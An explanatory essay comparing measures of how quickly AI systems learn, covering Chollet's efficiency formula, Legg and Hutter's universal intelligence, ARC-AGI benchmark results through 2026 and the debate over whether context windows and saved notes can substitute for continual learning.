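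*Generalization difficulty*, GD, measures how far the test goes beyond the training. It is the share of the solution that is still missing from the simplest program that does as well as possible in training, combined with the information the system started with. Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labeled "true", so the rule "true if greater than zero" fits both. The test point, at −0.1, is also labeled "true", so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the simplest rule from training is good enough for the test, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score.

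Finally, p is the probability of a particular course of training, which Chollet calls a *curriculum*. The sum covers only the courses that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that often fails to learn a task gets a lower score for it.

### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose two systems, Novice and Veteran, learn to recognise immune cells on one laboratory's slides. Both end up with the same solution, which is 1,000 bits long. That is unrealistically short, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. They reach the same skill at the same task, so ω × θ is the same for both and we can set it to 1.

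| | Novice | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of the solution known at the start | 200 | 600 |
| Priors, P | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bits of relevant, new information in training | 800 | 1,400 |
| Experience, E | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Generalization difficulty, GD | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Novice lacked 800 bits and learned each of them the first time. Veteran lacked only 400, but needed to see each one three and a half times on average. The two would tie on a skill test, but Novice scores more than three times as high as Veteran on Chollet's formula. If Novice reached the threshold on only 80% of the possible courses, its score would fall to 0.40.

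Suppose Veteran also absorbs everything the first time. Its experience falls to 0.4 and its score rises to 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.30. Veteran now needs half as much experience as Novice, so a laboratory short of time would choose it, but Novice still has the higher score. Veteran's head start lowers its score in two ways, by raising P and by lowering GD.

Chollet intends his measure to give systems less credit for skill that comes from prior knowledge, because he wants to measure the learner and not its makers' preparation. But the argument that fast learning would let AI close its other gaps is about how soon they close, and prior knowledge helps with that. A system with a lot of prior knowledge could close many gaps quickly and still have an unimpressive score on Chollet's measure.

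### Counting achievement across all environments

An older measure gives full credit for prior knowledge. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, including H. Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity", which is close to the keystone claim. They settled on a broader definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

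Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. V is the total reward the agent can expect, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit environment about one in a million. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

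Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. A simple program that records which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

Fast learning raises an agent's score because an agent earns less while it is learning what works. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 rounds the slower learner leads by 936 to 900. How much early rewards matter depends on the environment. But an agent that knew the answer from the start would do at least as well as one that had to learn it, so the improved Veteran would have an advantage over Novice. In this respect the measure is closer to what the keystone argument requires.

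The measure is less useful in other respects. Nobody can compute K exactly, and the ranking of two agents can change with the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their use of a wide range of environments but rejects that justification. Legg and Hutter also say they don't know how well a human would score, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Since people might do poorly on the measure, it is of little help in judging whether a system could learn their jobs.

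### Counting human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides those abilities into ten groups, including mathematics and long-term memory storage, using a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each group is worth 10% of the total score. To earn the points for memory storage, a system might have to summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before, or format a balance sheet to a standard that its user explained earlier in the week.

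In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, a total score of 27%, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. In August 2026, the group's website still listed only these two models, so the scores don't show how much later models have improved.

GPT-5 also scored zero on the adaptation item, in which a system has to work out an unstated sorting rule by being told whether each answer is right. Of all the items on the list, this one comes closest to fast learning from feedback, and it is worth 1% of the total.

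A single total can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a form of amnesia could still score 90%, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten groups. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages that don't let strengths make up for a complete failure. For example, GPT-5 scored 67% for fluency in retrieving what it knew and zero for avoiding made-up facts. The ordinary average of these scores is 33.5%, but the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, is close to zero.

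The keystone claim suggests another problem with equal weights. If GPT-5 had gained a perfect long-term memory, its total would have risen at once from 57% to 67%. If the claim is right, it would then have gained many of the remaining points by learning on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the ten abilities depend on one another, and call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. But their total measures a system's abilities at one moment, so it can't show how fast the system would improve.

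### Objections to Chollet's definition

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's depends on a quantity that nobody can compute. Proving that a program is the shortest solution requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Chollet suggests using a computable approximation. For practical comparisons, he recommends the simpler method of choosing systems with similar priors, fixing a level of skill, and seeing which system reaches it with the least experience. He tries to put these ideas into practice with his ARC-AGI tests. He also proposes training a system on one game and measuring how much practice it needs to reach a set level at related games that its developers did not know about. For example, a system trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends. This kind of test is less precise than the formula,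 but it measures something close to what the keystone argument is about.

Choosing systems with similar priors is hard. Chollet wants AI systems to start with roughly the knowledge people are born with, such as basic expectations about objects, other agents, small numbers and space, but he admits that psychologists have not settled what belongs on that list. Language models add another difficulty, because we could treat pretraining either as experience or as part of the model's priors. If we treat it as experience, the model's score drops each time it had to see the same relevant fact again. If we start the count after pretraining, P, the term for priors, includes each fact only once and can't exceed 1, however wasteful the pretraining was. The same model can therefore look like a slow or a fast learner, depending on how we count. The second way suits the keystone argument better, since a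 deployed model has already been pretrained.

The choice of scope is also open to dispute, and Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is subjective. He chooses human tasks partly because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule of thumb. A scope that included many such problems would make humans look unintelligent. A scope limited to office software would make some AI systems look intelligent, but neither result would show whether those systems could learn laboratory work.

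The formula doesn't include computation, so a system that needed a year of computation to learn from each example could have the same score as one that learned in a second. Chollet says that researchers could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk, but he left them out because he thought that efficient use of information was the most useful target for AI research at the time. Legg and Hutter argue that such terms don't belong in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we would not call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. That is a reasonable point about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't help predict how soon a gap will close.

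A system can also get a high score without keeping what it learns, because Chollet assumes, for simplicity, that it returns to its original state before each new task. Forgetting during a task lowers the score, since the system has to receive the same information again, but forgetting everything afterwards does not. Chollet says the framework could readily be extended to lifelong learning, but letting the system keep its state would not be enough. What it learned from one task would count among its priors for the next, so building on earlier skills might not raise its score at all. An extended formula would have to treat knowledge the system acquired itself differently from knowledge it started with.

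A more basic objection is that intelligence need not involve learning. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines it as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of the same concept. By this standard, a language model with fixed weights can be intelligent even if it can no longer learn, regardless of how efficiently it learned before. Legg and Hutter describe a similar disagreement about children, who learn quickly but can't yet do much of what adults can. The keystone argument depends only on the claim that fast learning leads to other abilities, not on how intelligence is defined, and it is compatible with the view that a model with fixed weights is already intelligent, useful or dangerous.

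### What a high score would support

A high score on Chollet's formula would mainly support premise 3, that the system learns fast enough to close a gap soon. It would show that the system needs little information to reach a given standard, even when the test differs from the practice, but the system might still need a lot of time, as in the six-month plant experiments.

It would partly support premise 1, that every gap is a skill the system could learn, but only for tasks within the scope. Even there, a high average can include a failure on one task. Suppose the scope contains ten equally important tasks. A system that scores 0.5 on nine of them and zero on the tenth averages 0.45, which is higher than a system that scores 0.4 on all ten. If a dangerous project requires all ten skills, only the system with the lower average could complete it. We would therefore need to see the result for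 each task.

The score would be almost no evidence for premise 2, that the system can get the data and feedback it needs. In Chollet's framework, the task provides the practice situations and any feedback. An efficient learner needs less of both, but it still needs people to give it access to them, for example by letting it use a laboratory. *What General Intelligence Requires* argues more broadly that no single advance in the design of AI systems can produce general intelligence, because some of its requirements concern law, institutions and economic incentives. That may be too strong as a claim about what a system could learn, but it is a reason not to infer what a system will be able to do from its learning efficiency alone.

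The formula doesn't support premise 5, about copies pooling what they learn, because it describes one system at a time. It also doesn't support premise 4, that the system keeps its skills and builds on them, because the system returns to its original state between tasks. To test premise 4, someone would have to teach a system to read the laboratory's slides, give it other work for a month, and then show it the slides again.

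## How quickly current models learn unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. That test and its two successors present unfamiliar tasks and give the system very little to learn from, so they come closer than most benchmarks to measuring how fast a system learns. Each task stands alone, so the tests don't measure whether a system keeps what it learned. Leading models scored below 1% on the third version in March 2026. By the end of November, five models had scored above 97%, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. The newer scores come from a more generous set-up, and how much that matters is disputed.

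### The grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Suppose the first example pairs a grid showing a green square outline on a black background with a second grid in which the cells inside the outline are yellow. We might guess that the rule is to paint the middle of every green shape. The next example has two outlines, one with a gap in its side, and only the unbroken one has yellow inside. In a third example, the outline is crooked, and the cells inside it are yellow right into the corners. The rule must be to fill whatever the green cells completely enclose. The solver then gets a larger grid with new shapes and must get every cell of the answer right.

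This puzzle requires the concepts of inside and outside, but nothing that people learn at school. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that the tests assume only "core knowledge", which people have at birth or acquire very early. A test in English would favour whoever had read more English.

People found ARC-AGI-1 easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). AI systems took five years to solve half the puzzles. The foundation's technical report on the third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that the best of 913 teams in a 2020 competition solved about 20%, using a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which briefly adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. Larger language models with more pretraining still did poorly. Language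 models improved when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to use extra computation to reason through each puzzle before answering.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that take several steps to work out. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 competition winner, which can run offline, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2.

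### Finding out the rules by acting

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses 135 small video games to test how well a model decides what to try, as a new employee or a scientist must. Grid puzzles don't test this because they provide all the evidence at the start. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The instructions to the model begin with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

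The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. For example, one game starts as a maze, then adds guards to fight and later moving patrols. To keep players from winning by luck, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed exceptions for opening levels.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level,

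level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves that affect the game count. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the last level counts five times as much as the first. Suppose a model matches the baseline on three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%, for the game.

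The baseline h is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco, paid them for a 90-minute session and gave them one attempt at each game. It accepted a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished it. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games because every game met this standard.

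Forum user momom2 objected in *momom2's shortform* that this method guarantees humans a high score and penalizes anything slightly below it. The human data partly support this. The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts (42%), so the typical participant would score well below 100%. People who gave up don't affect the median, so on the hardest levels the baseline reflects the better players. This baseline exaggerated how far models were behind ordinary people in March, but it also makes a score near 100% more impressive.

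### The results since March 2026

| Model | Date | Score with the Standard harness | Highest score from ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | – | 99.1% |
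| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize uses two harnesses for the same games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense a long history. Both Astra models and Gemini 4 Argon got their highest scores with the Provider Adapter.

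The fullest data are for GPT-6 Astra. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A leading model usually either fails to understand a game or understands it and plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even once they could finish the games.

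The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, which is much more than it costs to pay a person. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each attempt, plus $5 for each success. That comes to about $35 for each game solved, including failed attempts at the rate seen on the public games.

Scores from smaller models show that the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3 test something that the grids in ARC-AGI-2 do not. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, 83.9% and 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they score 72.4% and 2.6%. Differences between harnesses may explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

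### Training on similar puzzles

A model can do well on a new puzzle because it learns quickly or because it has practised on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize believes that practice has inflated scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as colour 3 and magenta as colour 6. ARC-AGI files use that code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. A developer can prepare a model in this way without the secret puzzles, by having a model generate millions of similar ones, checking the solutions by computer and training on the successful reasoning.

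For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them largely different mechanics. It also checks whether new games are too similar to old ones. Two games are probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The official leaderboard omits scores on the public games.

These measures prevent a model from memorising the private games, but they can't stop a developer from training on games of the same type. Opus 5 came under suspicion early because Anthropic developed it after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than ARC-AGI-3 had shown. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model stated the hidden rules of one conventional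 puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single bad result may be an isolated regression, and that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on Witness overall.

Both positions are compatible with a model that learns faster in general and has also had relevant practice. Speed gained from practice would count for less under Chollet's formula, but its source matters little to a user whose next task resembles the practice. The keystone argument also covers gaps that nobody has prepared the model for, and good results on Witness's more unusual games would be better evidence about those gaps than a slightly higher score on ARC-AGI-3.

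### Spending more on computing

A system can also get a better score by using more computation, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in late 2024. A year later, GPT-5.2 cost about $12 per puzzle, largely because it ran fewer attempts in parallel.

ARC Prize does not treat this as cheating. It publishes the cost next to the score and counts only actions, on the grounds that actions measure how much experience the system needed. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it also cut models off after five times the human number of actions on a level, so they couldn't try everything. In the earlier formula T = R × d + c, the test measures R, the rounds of practice, and ignores c, the computing time. That makes sense if we want to know about skills that are slow or expensive to practice, such as growing plants.

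GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that long reasoning before each move isn't essential. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings for reasoning effort, including "none". But with the Standard harness, raising the effort from "low" to "max" increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7% and reduced the cost from about $38,000 to $26,000. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline, though it designed the system for this kind of game.

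### Help from the harness

A harness can contain so much human knowledge that we can learn little about the model from its score. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. In a less obvious case, researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but the model still scored zero on a fifth. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't transfer reliably to unfamiliar games, and that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need them.

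In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much more consistent results with a harness called Schema. It has the model write the rules of the game as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. Claude models scored 99% on the public games this way, with no change to their weights. The researchers reran games that went badly with another model and counted the better result. The method is close to ordinary science, so it might work on other problems, but people still supplied it to the models.

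OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly because the official harness discarded its reasoning after each move. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old context raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With these changes, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Chollet replied, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits, but general settings that every customer can use are fair if the developer reports them and their cost. ARC Prize has since published both kinds of result for some models.

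The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's earlier 7.8% is misleading. But the adapter supplies no strategy for the games. It lets the model retain its recent reasoning, as human players can, so the adapter score seems fairer to compare with the human baseline. The Standard score instead measures how well a model decides what to write down.

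On this reading, the best models now learn short, unfamiliar games from less experience than people do. ARC Prize accepts that Astra has surpassed human efficiency on its test, but doesn't call it AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and most take people only a few minutes.

### How much data people need

The usual evidence that AI learns slowly is the amount of text used to train it. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or over 100,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

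This ratio counts only words, so it leaves out everything the child sees and touches, as well as the chance to ask questions. The model's text also covers law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so much of it teaches things that no 13-year-old knows. The winning BabyLM entries in 2023 did better on the competition's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words, which suggests that learning a language takes far less text than learning most of what people have written in it.

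Comparisons of how quickly people and programs learn games depend just as much on what we count. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, while human champions played for only a few years. But those few years exclude what the champions had already learned about screens, enemies and teamwork, all of which the program had to learn from scratch. A program can still learn a game quickly without prior knowledge. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues described in 2021, played each of 26 Atari games for two hours and scored slightly better than a human tester on the median game. It learned to predict what would happen next and used those predictions to plan, in effect using more computation to make up for less play.

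The contrast is also large for physical skills. In 2019 OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated practice to teach a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. A teenager can learn to drive in perhaps ten hours at the wheel, but those hours build on more than 15 years of seeing and moving.

### Whether evolution counts as training data

Some researchers think that counting even a whole lifetime of human experience leaves out too much, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, pretraining does for a model what evolution and childhood do for a person, so we should compare a person learning a new job with a model that has finished pretraining.

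An objection is that evolution could store very little knowledge in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, and only part of it concerns the brain. It also can't contain any English, chess or programming, since these are too recent. In his interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever accepted that evolution may have given people a great deal for vision and movement. He argued that it can't explain how well people learn language, mathematics and coding, and inferred that they may have a better learning method.

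The objection is strong against the idea that evolution *taught* people these skills, but weaker against the idea that it found the learning method itself, because a short set of instructions can be very valuable and very hard to find. If evolution did find the method, the nearest equivalent in AI is mainly researchers' work designing networks and training methods, and only partly the trillions of words that models are trained on.

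The answer to this question affects how impressed we should be by the human brain and whether we should think much more efficient training is possible. It matters little for how soon an existing system could close a gap, because evolution and pretraining are both finished by the time such a system exists.

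## Learning from the context window and from saved notes

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people did, without any change to its weights. Researchers disagree about how far this kind of learning can go, even when a harness saves notes for later sessions.

### How a model with fixed weights uses new examples

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it runs a *forward pass*, sending numbers through its layers once, in order. These temporary numbers are called *activations*, and the model's weights determine how each layer transforms them.

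Layers connect one part of the text to another through *attention*. At each position, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of which are lists of numbers. It compares the current query with the keys at earlier positions, and mixes the values there according to how well the keys match:

output = Σ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

Here q is the current query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value at position i, and q · kᵢ is larger when the query and key match better. Real models also rescale this number and make many such comparisons in every layer.

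Suppose our programmer has told the coding assistant where three kinds of file belong: code that answers requests, tests, and icons. It now has to place some new request-handling code, and the three remarks score 4, 1 and 0 against its query. The first remark gets about 94% of the attention, so its folder dominates the result. The model learned how to look things up during pretraining, but the folder came from the programmer, so the same weights would have led to a different answer if the programmer had named a different folder.

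Attention can do more than copy information from the context. *Solving a machine-learning mystery* (Zewe, 2023) reports that MIT researchers found that networks similar to language models can contain a smaller, linear model in their hidden layers and train it on the examples in the context. The small model consists of activations, so it can change while the large model's weights stay fixed, but it disappears when the context does.

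Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends partly on the definition. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter argues that it fits the mathematical definition, but that the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples it is given, and doesn't explicitly encode what it observes.

### Making room for months of work

Long contexts take a lot of computation. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, which takes about n²/2 comparisons per layer for a text of n tokens, or 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Some variants need less computation, but *GenericAgent* (2026) describes another problem with long windows: models are worse at retrieving information from the middle of a long text than from either end, and irrelevant material draws attention away from relevant material.

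Harnesses are therefore designed to keep the window short. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes *compaction*, in which the system summarizes hours of work in a few thousand tokens when the window fills up. A cruder method, which *LOCA-bench* (2026) calls context editing, removes old material by fixed rules. In *retrieval*, the harness keeps documents outside the window and inserts passages that seem relevant to the current task. A summary can omit a detail that matters later, and retrieval helps only if the search finds the right passage.

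An agent can also save a *skill*, a folder of instructions and resources that it opens when a task needs them. For instance, an agent that has worked out how to export images from a laboratory's microscope can save the program that does this. In the next session it only has to run the program, which is more reliable than rewriting it from a description.

Anthropic's *Memory tool* shows how a commercial system handles notes. When the tool is on, Claude checks a directory of memory files before it starts a task, and it can create, read, update and delete files there as it works. Claude reads files when it needs them instead of loading them all at the start, which leaves more of the window for the task. Claude's chat app has a separate feature that uses retrieval to search a user's past conversations.

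None of this guarantees that the model will follow its notes. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic tells users of Claude Code to write a *hook*, software that blocks the action whatever the model decides and is therefore dependable even if the model hasn't learned anything.

### Byrnes's argument that notes can't replace learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that no amount of context or note-taking adds up to what he calls "real" continual learning. His standard examples of it are the human brain, AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, and the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by trial and error. Each has a rule for choosing its next action and another that permanently changes its weights (or, in the brain, something like them) so that later actions are better.

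Byrnes thinks that discussions of language models focus too much on lost information. Real continual learning also builds new ways of understanding the world, each resting on earlier ones, and it can discover things that nobody has demonstrated. He says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert. A group of brilliant people sealed off from everyone else for a century would come out with new sciences. He doesn't believe that language models with very long context windows could do the same, though he says they might match what the people achieved in the first minute.

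Byrnes uses another thought experiment to question whether a model could acquire the ability to learn through imitation, given that its training text includes a great deal of writing by people who were learning. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, is trained to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as that network practises the game *Breakout* for a million steps. The transformer is then frozen and plays the game itself. It may play as well as the network it watched, but Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving for another 10 million moves, until it found strategies it had never seen.

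Byrnes says it would not. A perfect predictor with unlimited computing power could search through all possible programs and find the Q-network's own learning rule, but training a transformer searches only what a transformer can compute with its weights fixed. To imitate the Q-network's progress, the transformer would have to reproduce in its activations the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights, each depending on the one before. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where those changes lead is to make them, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it. He applies the same reasoning to models trained by reinforcement learning.

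Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few weight changes, so the disagreement is about how many. A reader of his argument trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples were 50 steps long, but the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. This is a counterexample to the broadest reading of Byrnes's claim, but a very small one, because the strategy requires only a running count and an average for each machine, far less information than a neural network contains.

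Researchers have reported more ambitious examples, in which a transformer trained on records of other programs learning seems to learn new tasks in context. Byrnes objects that the transformer may have learned the winning strategy from the later parts of those records. A better test would cut off each record while the program was still playing badly, then check whether the transformer went on to play better than anything in its training data. He knew of no study in which a transformer had passed such a test.

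### The model that had never seen linear algebra

Byrnes's best-known example concerns *linear algebra*, the mathematics of matrices (grids of numbers) and the transformations they represent. In this thought experiment, a developer removes the subject, and everything derived from it, from a model's training data, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. Byrnes asks whether the model could solve hard problems that the books don't answer and develop the subject further.

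Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not. Nearly every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors, for example, without first understanding how a matrix multiplies a vector. A human student changes over weeks of study, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model's weights don't change, so in each forward pass it has to make sense of the book again in the number of steps its layers allow.

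His main opponent in the discussion that followed agreed that the models of the time would fail, but did not think the design of language models made failure inevitable. The opponent pointed out that a model can think for longer than one forward pass, because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can go through a million layers in sequence. It could work out what a matrix does, write a short explanation and use that explanation from then on.

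Byrnes replied that the textbook already contains explanations, and that anything the model writes just adds to the textbook. If no text could explain eigenvectors to this model within one forward pass, writing more text won't help.

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can convey at most about 17 bits with each token it writes, while a layer's activations consist of thousands of numbers. Most of what the model works out in one pass therefore doesn't reach the first layer in the next pass.

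Some of it survives in the *KV cache*, where the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The opponent argued that this cache can substitute for updated weights. After the model writes a good explanation of a matrix, the activations stored at the explanation's final full stop might contain a rich representation of the concept, which the model could use directly when processing later tokens.

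Byrnes answered that stored information moves only upwards through the layers. When the model processes a new token, layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed about earlier tokens, but not what layer 60 computed. The model therefore can't use an understanding that took 60 layers to form until the new token has itself passed through about 60 layers. Both sides accept this restriction, but the opponent's case depends on the model compressing what it has understood into words simple enough for the early layers to use.

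Byrnes's opponent suggested that reinforcement learning could teach this skill. A model rewarded for solving problems from its own notes might learn to write analogies that suit it, to notice when it has not understood something, and to try another explanation. Byrnes still doubts that any suitable explanation exists. His opponent thought it plausible that one would exist for some model in the near future, and added that people's progress in linear algebra was also slow and messy.

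If we describe an eigenvector as an arrow that a transformation stretches without turning, a model that knows about arrows and stretching could probably use that description immediately. Neither side can determine from the architecture whether the model could then handle a whole subject built from such sentences without testing it. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on arithmetic in which the meaning of each symbol changed from one sequence to the next, so unfamiliar symbols are not an obstacle in themselves. But the researchers had trained the transformers on this kind of puzzle, so the method for solving it was already in the weights.

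The same reasoning explains why the ARC-AGI-3 results don't refute Byrnes. The games are new, but they combine familiar things such as mazes and guards. He similarly says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could, without learning anything new, do programming tasks that take a person a day. New mathematics from AI systems is better evidence against him, but only where it involves new concepts. A proof of an old conjecture may need only concepts from the training data.

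### Experiments with missing knowledge

A decisive experiment would give hard, original linear algebra problems to a model of current size that had no linear algebra in its training data. It would test the model under three conditions: without any textbook, with textbooks and unlimited room for notes, and after further training on the same textbooks. Byrnes's view implies that the books in the context would help little. If they helped as much as the training, he would be wrong. If neither helped, we could not attribute the model's failure to its fixed weights.

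Nobody appears to have run this experiment at that scale. Training would be expensive, and removing linear algebra would also remove much of physics, statistics and computer science. However, several smaller experiments come fairly close.

*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with five billion weights only on material that an American child might meet by the end of fifth grade, at about age 11, and then tested it on mathematics from higher grades. Putting three worked solutions to similar problems in the context produced no gain on the higher-grade problems and only a modest gain on work at or below fifth-grade level. Written explanations didn't help either.

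This is what Byrnes would expect, but it doesn't show that fixed weights were the cause. When Li and colleagues also changed the model's weights through reinforcement learning, practice on problems from all grades helped it no more with the advanced material than practice on elementary problems did. The same procedure improved a comparison model trained on ordinary data much more. Li and colleagues warn that learning from context may be weaker in a model this small than in a leading one. The model also had only three worked solutions to learn from, which is much less than a shelf of textbooks and months to write notes.

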